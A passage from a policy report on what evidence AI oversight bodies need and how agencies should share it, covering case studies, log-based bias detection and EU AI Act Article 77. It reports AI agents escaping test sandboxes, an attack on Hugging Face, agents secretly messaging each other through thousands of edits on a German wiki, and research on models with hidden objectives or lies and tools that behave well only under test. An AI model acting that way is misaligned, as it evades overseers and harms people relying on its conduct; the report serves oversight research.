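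California's Attorney General has direct legal powers that the researchers did not. The office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but has not answered the office's detailed questions about those incidents. A court may eventually force OpenAI to answer. Despite its powers, the office said four months after the attack that it still lacked much of the evidence.

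### The five cases compared

The last column is a judgment about what might have happened, so it is less certain than the others.

| Case | Who noticed first | Who held the decisive evidence | Who lacked it, and for how long | Would direct access have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise (driverless car) | The collision was public; NHTSA told the DMV about the later movement | Cruise | The DMV, for about ten days | The DMV had it, but needed a right to the complete recording |
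| Robodebt (simple automation) | Benefit recipients | Government departments | The Ombudsman, for about six years | The Ombudsman had it in law; a way to check the reply would probably have helped |
| Dutch childcare benefits (manual checks and a risk-classification system) | A daycare centre and a childminding agency | The tax office | The AP, for at least part of a 14-month investigation | Yes, to prove the violation, but the AP needed a tip first |
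| Grok (generative AI) | Users and researchers | The images were public; X held its internal records | Several authorities lacked the internal records; the Commission's case was still open in December 2026 | Little for detection, more for establishing responsibility |
| Hugging Face (AI agents in testing) | Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part | Law enforcement could not identify the attacker from Hugging Face's report; the companies did so four days later | Possibly, if an agency had seen OpenAI's records before the attack |

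The first suspicion usually came from someone who could see many cases at once, such as the daycare centre, or from the press, which also alerted Italy's data protection authority to the ChatGPT breach. Direct access did not produce the first suspicion in any of these examples, but it became useful later, when the AP had to prove discrimination and the DMV wanted the rest of a video.

A gatekeeper between Cruise and the DMV might not have done better, since it would presumably have received the same shortened video and then had to forward it. Its engineers could have helped by asking why the recording stopped where it did. The Cruise case is a stronger argument for having two agencies question a company separately and then compare the answers than for having a gatekeeper.

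Better access also can't help an agency that doesn't use the evidence it already has. The acting Ombudsman left his doubts out of a report, and the Office of Thrift Supervision criticised Washington Mutual's lending for years without taking formal action. Some of the worst delays in the table would have continued no matter which agency held the files.

None of the five overseers had to get evidence through another agency, as an equality body may have to under Article 77. The cases show that organisations mislead overseers who can compel answers and punish false ones. Organisations may well mislead overseers with neither power more often, but these five cases can't establish that because all the overseers had both.

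### The harms nobody has found

The five cases include only harms that somebody discovered, so we cannot infer from them how many others remain hidden. The hidden harms probably also differ from the known ones.

Suppose AI systems cause 100 serious harms in a year. Twenty are conspicuous, like Grok's images, and 80 are quiet, like a hiring tool that passes over some older applicants. If the public learns of 90% of the conspicuous harms and 5% of the quiet ones, a list of known harms will contain 18 conspicuous harms and 4 quiet ones. The list would omit 78 harms, 76 of them quiet, so a reader could wrongly conclude that most harms are conspicuous and that victims and journalists usually find them. An overseer is most likely to need logs to find the quiet harms.

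OpenAI's other incidents show how much can go undisclosed. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that models had escaped a test environment. It warned that other developers might have had similar incidents and not disclosed them. By September, Meta had also disclosed an escape.

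In late August, independent researchers searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents found more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki for programmers, according to Reuters. The agents had used the site to send each other messages. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI maintained that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and that it had disclosed relevant incidents. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it received it (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*), so it is unclear whether the Commission knew before the researchers did.

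The researchers later found at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). They could find these incidents because the agents had left public traces. The same search would have missed agents that broke into a private system and left no trace.

The way these cases were selected also makes overseers look worse than they are. If an inspector finds a fault early and the company fixes it, there may be no scandal or public inquiry, and so nothing to put in the table. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits case are well documented because oversight failed for so long that governments had to investigate. No inspection uncovered any of these five harms, but that is weak evidence that inspections rarely work.

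Researchers can rely less on complaints by searching for harm across a whole population. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Other links were weaker, including old search entries and pages that placed a member's biography beside a tool for making such images. Shultz and colleagues criticise EU rules for depending on victims to find and report the images. Their audit did not depend on victims, but it could still miss images on other sites or under other names.

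Another way to estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered is to compare two independent searches. Suppose researchers find 20 incidents at a company, the company's own review finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The researchers found a third of the company's 15, which suggests that their 20 are about a third of all incidents, or roughly 60 in total. The two lists contain 30 different incidents, so about another 30 would remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that every incident is equally easy to find and that finding one in the first search doesn't affect the second. If both searches mostly find the same conspicuous incidents, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

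## What access does an AI oversight body need?

An overseer usually needs records of what an AI system did more than it needs the system's code. It can find a pattern of harm in the logs, and can often find the cause by running the system on new inputs. Access to a model's internal workings matters most when a company may be giving false answers, or when the model's outputs aren't enough to answer the question. The EU AI Office can demand nearly all of this from developers of general-purpose models, while its British and American counterparts mostly see what developers agree to show them.

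### Matching evidence to the task

| Task | Necessary | Useful | What the overseer can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning that a system exists | A register, or a right to ask organisations what they use | Complaints, press reports, tips from staff | Systems that their owners hide or don't regard as AI |
| Noticing a pattern of harm | Logs with outcomes, and a way to group the people in them | Complaints, incident reports, the provider's test results | People who never reached the system, and groups that the data don't identify |
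| Finding the cause | Live queries to the version in use | Documents, training data, interviews, source code, model weights | Causes outside the system, such as a job advert that puts off older people |
| Checking a fix | New logs, and the same test on the old and new versions | The company's record of what it changed | New harm to a different group |

A register is the easiest way to learn that the hiring tool exists, but the entry may not name the supermarket as a customer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on product checks, lets market surveillance authorities ask a company about its distribution network and about other products with the same technical characteristics. An authority that found one biased tool could therefore trace the other employers using it. Registers and customer lists don't help with a system that its owner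 keeps secret, like the Dutch tax office's blacklist, so overseers also need tips. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

Complaints and incident reports can start a case, but they cover only harm that someone has recognised. Logs cover everyone the tool assessed, though not people it never assessed, such as an older applicant who gave up halfway through the online questionnaire.

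Finding the cause takes a wider range of evidence. Technical documents list the tool's inputs, and the training data may show that past recruiters favoured younger people. Interviews can reveal which records exist and why someone chose a setting, though staff may forget or protect themselves. If a programmer wrote the faulty rule, as with Robodebt's income averaging, the source code shows it directly. Source code reveals much less about a tool built on a language model, because the tool's behaviour depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. An inspector can't simply read a preference for recent graduates from those numbers.

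The most direct test is to change one detail and see whether the result changes. Suppose that moving the graduation date back 25 years turns a pass into a rejection for 12% of CVs. If a tester submits 25 pairs of CVs that differ only in that date, there is a 96% chance that at least one pair gets different results. Tools built on language models can give different results for the same CV, so the tester would have to repeat each pair. The test also can't show how many real applicants lost out, so the overseer still needs the logs.

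If the software company responds by removing graduation dates, the tool may still infer age from the length of a CV. The overseer would need to run the same pairs through the old and new versions and then check new logs.

### How many decisions are enough?

The number of logged decisions an overseer needs depends mainly on the size of the gap. The supermarket's tool rejects 82% of applicants over 50 and 70% of younger ones, and one applicant in five is over 50. Suppose the equality body wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, using a test that would wrongly flag a fair tool 5% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of older applicants it needs, n:

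n = (1.96 × √(1.25 × p × (1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b) ÷ 4))² ÷ d²

In the formula, a and b are the rejection rates for older and younger applicants, p is the overall rejection rate (72.4%) and d is the gap (12 percentage points). The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets, and the 1.25 and 4 from the ratio of four younger applicants to each older one. The answer is 128 older applicants, or about 640 applications in all, which the supermarket receives in just over three weeks.

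Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. If the tool rejected 76% of older applicants, the equality body would need about 2,700 applications to detect the 6-point gap. For a 3-point gap it would need about 11,200, which is more than the supermarket receives in a year. A company that deletes its logs after six months would never hold enough, so the overseer would have to combine logs from several employers or start collecting copies.

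This also affects how well the equality body can check a fix. If it finds no significant gap in the first 640 decisions after an update, the 12-point gap is probably gone, but a 3-point gap could easily remain.

Poor data on age also raise the number of applications needed. Suppose the logs contain graduation years but not ages, and the equality body uses the graduation years to guess who is over 50. It might wrongly put 400 of the 8,000 younger applicants in the older group and 400 of the 2,000 older applicants in the younger group. The measured gap would then shrink from 12 points to 9, and the number needed would rise from 640 to about 1,160.

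### How a summary table can hide the gap

A provider might offer a table of results instead of the logs. Suppose the software company has one other customer, an understaffed chain of care homes that sets a low cut-off. The tool treats older and younger applicants there equally.

| Passed by the tool | Under 50 | Over 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermarket | 2,400 of 8,000 (30%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) |
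| Care homes | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 900 of 1,500 (60%) |
| Both together | 3,600 of 10,000 (36%) | 1,260 of 3,500 (36%) |

If the company sends only the bottom row, every number in it is correct, but the gap no longer shows. The care homes pass a higher proportion of their applicants, and more of those applicants are older, which offsets the supermarket's low pass rate for older people.

Age bands can have a similar effect. If 3,000 of the supermarket's younger applicants are in their forties and pass at the usual 30%, a table comparing people over 40 with everyone else would show a gap of less than 5 points.

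An overseer needs either individual records or the right to choose how the company groups them. Individual records are better, because the overseer may not think of the right grouping until it has seen the data.

A dishonest company could also alter the logs. The equality body could use the forty complaints to detect this, although they were very weak evidence of bias. To equalise the pass rates by deleting records, the company would have to remove 800 of the 1,640 older applicants it rejected. If the equality body then looked up the complainants in the logs, it would find about half of them missing.

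### What deeper access adds

Black-box access lets outsiders only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that this is insufficient for rigorous audits. White-box access adds the model's weights and the intermediate calculations it makes on the way to an answer, and grey-box access lies in between. *Access Denied* (2025) also describes outside-the-box access, which covers documents, methods and internal test results.

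A 2025 experiment supported Casper's side. Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams look for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. But the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which it needed.

More recent work measures how much each kind of access helps with a particular task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built 1,650 small models with known gaps between two groups and trained other programs, called probes, to estimate each gap from limited information. Giving the larger probes more of a model's answers, up to 100, cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while giving them access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

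These models had just five inputs, far fewer than a CV contains. The finding probably still applies to CV screening, because an auditor can measure a gap in pass rates without knowing how the model produced its outputs. An equality body that has to choose between more logs and the model's weights should usually take the logs.

Access to internals mattered more when the developer cheated. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however much data it had. A probe with access to all the internal layers scored roughly 0.7 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It would still produce many false alarms at that level.

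In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies by four large language models. A probe given one internal layer and 100 replies scored 0.92, slightly better than one given 3,000 replies and no internal layers. Using both raised the score to 0.98. But probes with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, and for some of these, more access made the results worse. A regulator shouldn't assume that access to a model's weights will let it detect when the model is lying.

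Deeper access also doesn't replace records of real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

### Trying new inputs

A right to a provider's data sets doesn't by itself let a regulator try new inputs. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Article 74(12) of the AI Act lets regulators observe a system's outputs on fixed data but not obtain new predictions. The text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page supports this reading, because it mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another, only as a way to reach the provider's documents and data sets. If the software company tested its tool only on CVs with recent graduation dates, an inspector couldn't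 learn from those tests how the tool treats someone who graduated in 1988.

But market surveillance authorities have other powers. Regulation 2019/1020 lets them acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and lets authorities use them remotely. An inspector could therefore pose as an employer, subscribe to the hiring tool and submit pairs of CVs. So the claim is right about Article 74(12) but not about the authority's powers as a whole.

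The covert route has limits. The EU wrote the sampling power with physical products in mind, and a company might dispute whether a subscription to an online service counts as a sample. A new account would also lack the supermarket's settings. Equality bodies don't have the sampling power.

An overseer that can't run a tool can still get some idea of what drives its decisions by studying past ones. A common method is to train an imitation of the tool and experiment on that. Rawal and colleagues tried this on data from an audit of Amazon's product rankings. Two equally accurate imitations gave different explanations of which features mattered, so Amazon could have blamed an unwelcome finding on the choice of imitation. Their alternative method skips the imitation and looks for the features that best predict the real decisions. With it, they found that it mattered whether Amazon itself sold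 the product, which the imitations had missed.

That method finds predictors, which may not be causes. If older applicants are less often available at night, both graduation year and availability will predict rejection, and only a test that changes one of them at a time can separate their effects.

Live queries can mislead an overseer, because a company can build a tool that behaves well on artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments on models that secretly relied on race or gender. In nine of them, two standard methods based on artificial inputs ranked the hidden feature as most important no more than 5% of the time. A method based on real decisions did so more than 89% of the time in every experiment. An overseer that suspects deception should therefore get both logs and live queries.

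### Evidence that disappears

An order to preserve evidence is most useful early, before the overseer knows what it will need. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. The data a model holds in memory while it answers may last only moments. Logs and the databases a system consults last longer but can change, while model files and training records last longest.

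In one hypothetical case, an AI financial adviser starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm using the agent can check its instructions, its logs and the documents it looked up. The model's developer can check whether someone corrupted the training data. A regulator that sees only inputs and outputs has to guess whether the instructions, the documents or the training data caused the behaviour. If the developer then updates the model without telling anyone, the regulator can't reproduce the behaviour. Researchers haven't yet settled on a standard way for an outsider to confirm which version of a model gave an answer.

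A preservation order should therefore cover the instructions and reference documents the system was using, as well as its logs, settings and model version. Regulation 2019/1020 lets market surveillance authorities take copies of evidence, but its list of minimum powers doesn't include an order to preserve it. Except in urgent cases, the regulation also gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against it. Lawmakers who add preservation orders should let them take effect at once and have the authority hear the company afterwards, because a company can't restore a log it has deleted, and an unnecessary order mostly just requires extra storage.

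### What existing bodies can demand

| Body | What it can require by law | What depends on agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Information about general-purpose models, and access to them, including code and weights | Early discussions before a formal request |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing from developers | Access to models for testing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing from developers | Access to models for testing |
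| California's emergency office, under SB 53 | Mainly reports of critical safety incidents | Details of incidents outside the legal definition |
| New York State, under the RAISE Act | Mainly reports of safety incidents | Details of incidents outside the legal definition |

The AI Office has by far the strongest powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Office may ask for, including source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Office may also tell the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation, because the developer could otherwise learn the test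 questions and prepare the model for them.

Mätzler reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Before that, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Access to weights wouldn't have solved that problem, because the office didn't know there was anything to investigate.

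CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces these to agreements that CAISI's predecessor signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. By May 2026 the agreements also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI. An executive order in June 2026 expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within government, is in a similar position because Parliament hasn't given it the power to demand models.

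Voluntary agreements can still influence developers. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed a model at the US government's request, although it objected. That same month the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. A developer may cooperate more readily if it knows the government has powers like these, but an agency that can block a model still needs evidence to decide whether it should.

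Companies can also set the terms of voluntary access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions (Goyal et al.). They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced systems, at the developer's discretion.

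Developers may now offer more access. Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Embedded evaluators could see far more than outside auditors, but they would be less independent, and a company could end the arrangement.

The state laws are compulsory but narrow. Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office. Goyal and colleagues explain that the Hugging Face break-in didn't count because the law defines these incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Perez finds that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't provide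 the power to halt a system. California's Attorney General has subpoenaed OpenAI, but the power to subpoena companies comes from other laws.

### Secrecy, privacy, security and staff

Companies can reasonably worry about trade secrets even when an overseer asks only to query a model, because researchers have used queries to extract training data and train cheaper copies of models. But a few hundred queries about CVs reveal much less than unlimited use, and a log of scores and outcomes reveals little about how a tool works. An overseer that asks for logs first and code last will rarely need the most sensitive material. The AI Act already treats access to source code as a last resort.

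Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing logs, because the supermarket's logs contain the CVs of thousands of people who never agreed to an investigation. But a table of each applicant's age band, availability, score and outcome would be enough to compare pass rates, without names or full CVs. With the complainants' consent, the equality body could use their application numbers to check for missing records. Removing too much detail is risky, though. *Access Denied* warns that auditors with poor data are vulnerable to doubts about their methods and to retaliation from companies.

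Security matters most for model weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards. An overseer can reduce this risk by examining the model on the developer's premises. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must check their security arrangements and any contracts they had with the developer during at least the previous 12 months.

The lack of skilled staff is harder to answer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that governments struggle to provide the expertise needed to oversee AI agents. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. 高 reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was.

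Regulation 2019/1020 helps somewhat by providing for shared EU testing facilities and letting member states charge companies for testing products that turn out to break the rules. The work also varies in difficulty, since an analyst with a spreadsheet can compare pass rates but few people can examine a large model's weights. A shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to limit which agencies get access to weights, but not to deny an equality body the logs.

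### Minimum rights for three types of body

The table sets out the least that each type of body needs to do its job.

| Right | Technical regulator | Rights body | Incident investigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn which systems exist and who uses them | Yes | Yes | For systems linked to the incident |
| Get individual logged decisions or actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, from before and after the incident |
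| Have evidence preserved at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get documents and test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put new inputs to the version in use | Yes | Through a tester that must run the inputs it chooses | Yes |
| See source code and weights | If other evidence is insufficient | No | If other evidence is insufficient |
| Question staff | Yes | In writing | In person |

A technical regulator, such as a market surveillance authority or the AI Office, needs the widest access because it has to judge systems that nobody has complained about yet. It should be able to choose test inputs without showing them to the provider first. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, from queries with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information.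 A regulator could start at the lowest level that suits the question, as long as it has the legal power to get more access.

A rights body can do without code and weights, because it mainly needs to know who was harmed and whether the organisation had a good reason. It needs individual records, for the reasons in the summary table. It also needs a quick way to get logs preserved, because it may hear of a problem months after the first rejections. If it can't run tests itself, it should at least choose the test inputs.

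An incident investigator usually knows that something went wrong and has to reconstruct how. That requires a complete record of a fixed period, which Cruise didn't give the DMV at first. The investigator also needs to query the model involved, which METR and Redwood Research couldn't do at OpenAI, and to interview staff separately from their managers. An investigator should also be able to follow a new lead without renegotiating the questions, and the company shouldn't have the final say on what the report leaves out.

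## On what terms should one agency hold evidence for another?

An equality body's right to a hiring tool's logs can be strong or weak, depending on what the gatekeeper agency may do with its request. The body has something close to direct access if the gatekeeper must pass the request on at once and can't refuse, but little more than permission to ask if the gatekeeper can decide whether the body needs the logs and take as long as it likes. Direct access can be slow too, since a company can contest a demand in court for months.

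The choice between direct and routed access is one of degree and depends on the detailed rules. Under good rules, the gatekeeper agency would coordinate requests for documents and logs but not decide whether the overseer needs them. It would also have a fixed deadline, and the overseer could go straight to the company if the gatekeeper missed it.

### Nine rules and what they cost

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Earlier case that supports it |
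| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The overseer judges its own need | Refusal and circular threshold tests | Some unnecessary requests | The OTS refused the FDIC access to Washington Mutual in 2006 |
| A fixed deadline | Delay and deleted logs | Hasty or incomplete answers | BaFin could not set a deadline for the panel examining Wirecard |
| Written reasons for refusal | Refusals that nobody can check | A little staff time | The OTS gave its reasons in 2006, and the FDIC got them overturned in ten weeks |
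| Silence lets the overseer proceed | Waiting indefinitely | Demands that the gatekeeper might have narrowed | *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* |
| An appeal | Refusals that serve the gatekeeper's interests | Months or years | The EDPB ordered Ireland to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data |
| A right to step in | A gatekeeper that investigates badly or not at all | Duplicate work | BaFin took over the Wirecard examination only after the company's insolvency filing |
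| Copies sent at source | Evidence the overseer doesn't know about | More copies to protect | American states' merger filing laws |
| Joint inspections | Staff who overlook what another agency needs | Travel and scarce experts | FDIC examiners routinely joined OTS examinations until 2005 |
| A say in test design | Tests that can't reveal the harm | Slower preparation | METR and Redwood Research couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face attack |

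### Who judges need

Even the critics of Article 77 accept that access should have conditions. In the joint statement that the College voor de Rechten van de Mens sent to the Dutch senate, Equinet and ENNHRI call necessity and proportionality appropriate limits. It is harder to decide who should apply them.

A gatekeeper that checks whether each request is necessary may spend more time on the checks than they save. Suppose it takes three days to answer a request for documents and half a day to decide whether the request is necessary. Over 100 requests, the checks take 50 days. If 10 requests turn out to be unnecessary, refusing them saves only 30 days. The checks save time only if more than one request in six is unnecessary. This calculation leaves out any harm that goes undetected because the gatekeeper wrongly refused a request.

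Checking requests can save time when they are for technical tests. If a test takes 40 days and the gatekeeper needs two days to decide whether to run it, checking saves time overall once more than one request in 20 is unnecessary. Article 77 fits this reasoning fairly well, because it requires a "reasoned request" only for testing. IHREC wanted official guidance to confirm that a fundamental rights body needn't give extended reasons to see documents, and that an authority can't refuse a request for being poorly argued if it gives some minimal reasoning.

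An overseer that decides for itself whether it needs evidence could abuse that power. A company should be able to challenge a request in court, but the evidence must stay intact in the meantime. Publishing the number of requests each body makes would also show whether one makes far more than the others.

### Deadlines and silence

A deadline set in days lets an overseer show when the gatekeeper is late, whereas "without undue delay" leaves that to be argued in court. Staff may respond to a fixed deadline by sending whatever they have on the last day, so each kind of evidence should have its own deadline. The supermarket can export its logs within days, while a large technical file may take longer to check for trade secrets.

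Lawmakers then have to decide what happens if the other agency hasn't answered by the deadline. If its silence has no legal effect, the overseer keeps waiting. If silence counts as a refusal, the overseer can at least appeal, but the evidence may be gone before the appeal is decided. The most helpful rule would let the overseer demand the evidence from the company once the deadline passes.

The overseer's right to step in should depend on something it can see for itself, such as a missed deadline. To step in, BaFin needed "substantial doubts" about an examination it knew little about. But a busy gatekeeper may let deadlines pass because it knows the overseer will do the work. The overseer would then have the documents but not the help of the gatekeeper's engineers, so the gatekeeper's duty to help should continue after the overseer steps in.

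The AI Office must give reasons if it declines a national authority's request to act. Article 77 puts no such duty on a market surveillance authority that refuses an equality body, although a country's general administrative law may. A sentence or two of reasons is often enough for the equality body to respond. For example, if the authority writes that the tool doesn't use applicants' ages, the equality body can point out that the tool uses graduation years.

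### Copies, inspections and tests

When the AI Office uses its new powers to request information from a company, Article 75a(3) of the European Union's amended AI Act requires it to send a copy of the request to the market surveillance authority where the company or its legal representative is based. This is a limited form of copying at source, because the national authority sees the questions but not necessarily the answers, and fundamental rights bodies receive neither.

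Extending the rule to these lists of questions would do little harm. They contain few trade secrets, and sharing them can't spoil a surprise inspection because the company has already received them. The equality body would learn that an investigation exists and could check whether anyone had asked about age.

The AI Office may appoint inspectors from the authorities that enforce the AI Act, if those authorities agree. An equality body usually isn't one of those authorities, but the Office can also appoint independent experts. A discrimination lawyer who is present when inspectors choose which records to copy can immediately point out a relevant field. The equality body would have to spare that lawyer for several days, so joint inspections make sense for important cases rather than for every request.

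Fundamental rights bodies already have a right to "close involvement" in tests, but its meaning is disputed. According to IHREC, draft guidance from late 2025 would have required the authority to consult the body on the test plan, name a contact person, and share the detailed outputs and conclusions. IHREC wanted involvement at every stage. If testers found halfway through that the hiring tool infers age from the length of a CV, a body still involved could ask for new CVs that vary in length, while one consulted only at the start could just read about the finding afterwards.

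### What the Irish commission proposed

IHREC's letter of December 2025 proposed practical terms as well as objecting to the new route:

- **Serious incidents.** An authority would notify fundamental rights bodies on the same day or the next working day, and send further details later.
- **Early referrals.** An authority that saw signs of a risk to rights would tell these bodies before deciding whether to open a formal evaluation. The referral would be "no prejudice", meaning that it would not imply a breach.
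- **Testing.** Guidance would set indicative outer time limits, with a fast track for urgent risks.
- **Requests.** Each country would have one structured gateway for standard notifications and cooperation, and would send the relevant information on to every body concerned.

When notice is sent quickly, the first message will sometimes be wrong, so the follow-up matters. Early referrals will also produce false alarms, but they are still worth having because a lawyer at the equality body could recognise discrimination before a product inspector closes the file. Keeping the referrals confidential would limit the damage to companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

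IHREC would run the gateway through the market surveillance system and its single point of contact. It therefore accepts central coordination and objects only to needing central permission, so the two sides disagree less than the dispute over Article 77 suggests.

IHREC also wanted each body to choose between raw data and an explanation that a non-specialist can follow. In the hiring case, the equality body would want raw logs but an explanation of the technical file. If an authority withheld something as confidential, the body could ask a court for directions.

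### Guidance and national protocols

The European Commission's staff issued their first interpretative note on Article 77 in October 2024, as Bertuzzi reported. *Αρχές για τα θεμελιώδη δικαιώματα άρθρου 77 του Κανονισμού για την ΤΝ* (Γυφτοκώστα, 2025), a study for the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, reproduces it in full. The note mainly helped governments decide which bodies to list. In it, the staff also explained that the Article 77 powers come directly from the AI Act, so a body doesn't need a national law or protocol before it can use them.

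The draft revision that IHREC criticised was due on 9 December 2025 to go before a subgroup of the AI Board, which brings together the member states. Lawmakers then rewrote Article 77, which made the first note's account of document requests out of date. In early December 2026, the European Commission's page on the Board listed four meetings that year but no Article 77 note among the documents the Board had endorsed. The note's absence doesn't prove that the revision was abandoned, because the first note was a staff document and may never have needed the Board's endorsement.

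Ireland now has some of the arrangements that IHREC wanted. The Irish parliament's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) provides for a single point of contact and a cooperation forum. The earlier bill required the forum to meet at least quarterly, according to the Irish Computer Society's *Ireland's New Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). Quarterly meetings are frequent enough for agreeing on forms and response times, but too rare for handling a request for logs that are about to expire.

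It is unclear whether any country has adopted a protocol with maximum response times. Γυφτοκώστα shows why such a protocol would help, using Greek plans for AI that translates court documents and transcribes testimony. Four Greek bodies could each have a reason to investigate errors in that system. She asks which would start, which of two ministries it would write to, how the four would exchange confidential information and how long they would have. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights planned a meeting of Article 77 bodies to discuss such difficulties (FRA, 2026).

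### Five objections

Companies have good reason to worry about duplicate demands. By May 2025, 25 member states had listed a total of 210 fundamental rights bodies, an average of about eight each, and Belgium, Germany and Spain had each listed more than 20. Few of these bodies would investigate the same tool, since the lists include media regulators and labour inspectorates. But if nine did, and the software company needed four days to answer each separately, it would spend 36 days answering them. If a contact point reused the first answer and each later request took the company half a day, the total would be eight days, even if the contact point refused no requests.

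The second objection is that extra copies make a leak more likely. If each of nine agencies had a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 9%. A single store would leave fewer places for a leak to start, but one breach could expose every company's files. Agencies can reduce both risks by sending the equality body a table of scores and outcomes and keeping source code where it is. Ireland's new law also bans unauthorised disclosure of confidential information.

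Using evidence for a new purpose may be unfair to a company that handed over its file for a product check and then faces a discrimination claim based on it. Article 77 already permits this reuse. The Commission's first note explains that one agency can be both a market surveillance authority and a fundamental rights body, and that without Article 77 it couldn't use documents it obtained in the first role for an investigation in the second. A reasonable limit would let the equality body use the file to enforce equality law but not pass it to, say, the tax office.

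The fourth objection concerns independence. A rights body that sends every request through another agency reveals whom it is investigating, which is awkward if that agency answers to a ministry under suspicion. The duty to cooperate is also mutual, so a small equality body could end up spending its time on the authority's cases. Equinet and ENNHRI wanted the duty to reflect each body's resources and separate mandate. Where one agency has both roles, the Commission's note calls for a clear separation of functions. That could mean different staff and a written record of each request, even between colleagues.

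Finally, a deadline achieves little without staff to meet it, and most member states were late even to name a contact point. Answering document requests need not take much staff time. If Ireland's nine bodies each made ten requests a year, and each request took three working days to answer, the authorities would need 270 working days a year, or a little more than one full-time official. Technical tests would take far more time. The AI Office can recover all its supervision and enforcement costs, including staff costs, from companies that break the rules, but it still has to pay for investigations that find nothing wrong.

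A shortage of staff at the gatekeeper is a reason to let overseers bypass it. If the authority can't process a request, stopping the equality body from writing directly to the supermarket saves the authority no work and leaves the evidence with the supermarket.

### The hiring case on weak and strong terms

Suppose the equality body requests the supermarket's logs and the software company's technical file, first on weak terms and then on strong ones. The weak terms follow a minimal reading of Article 77:

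- the market surveillance authority judges need;
- it has no fixed deadline;
- it consults the equality body once about any test.

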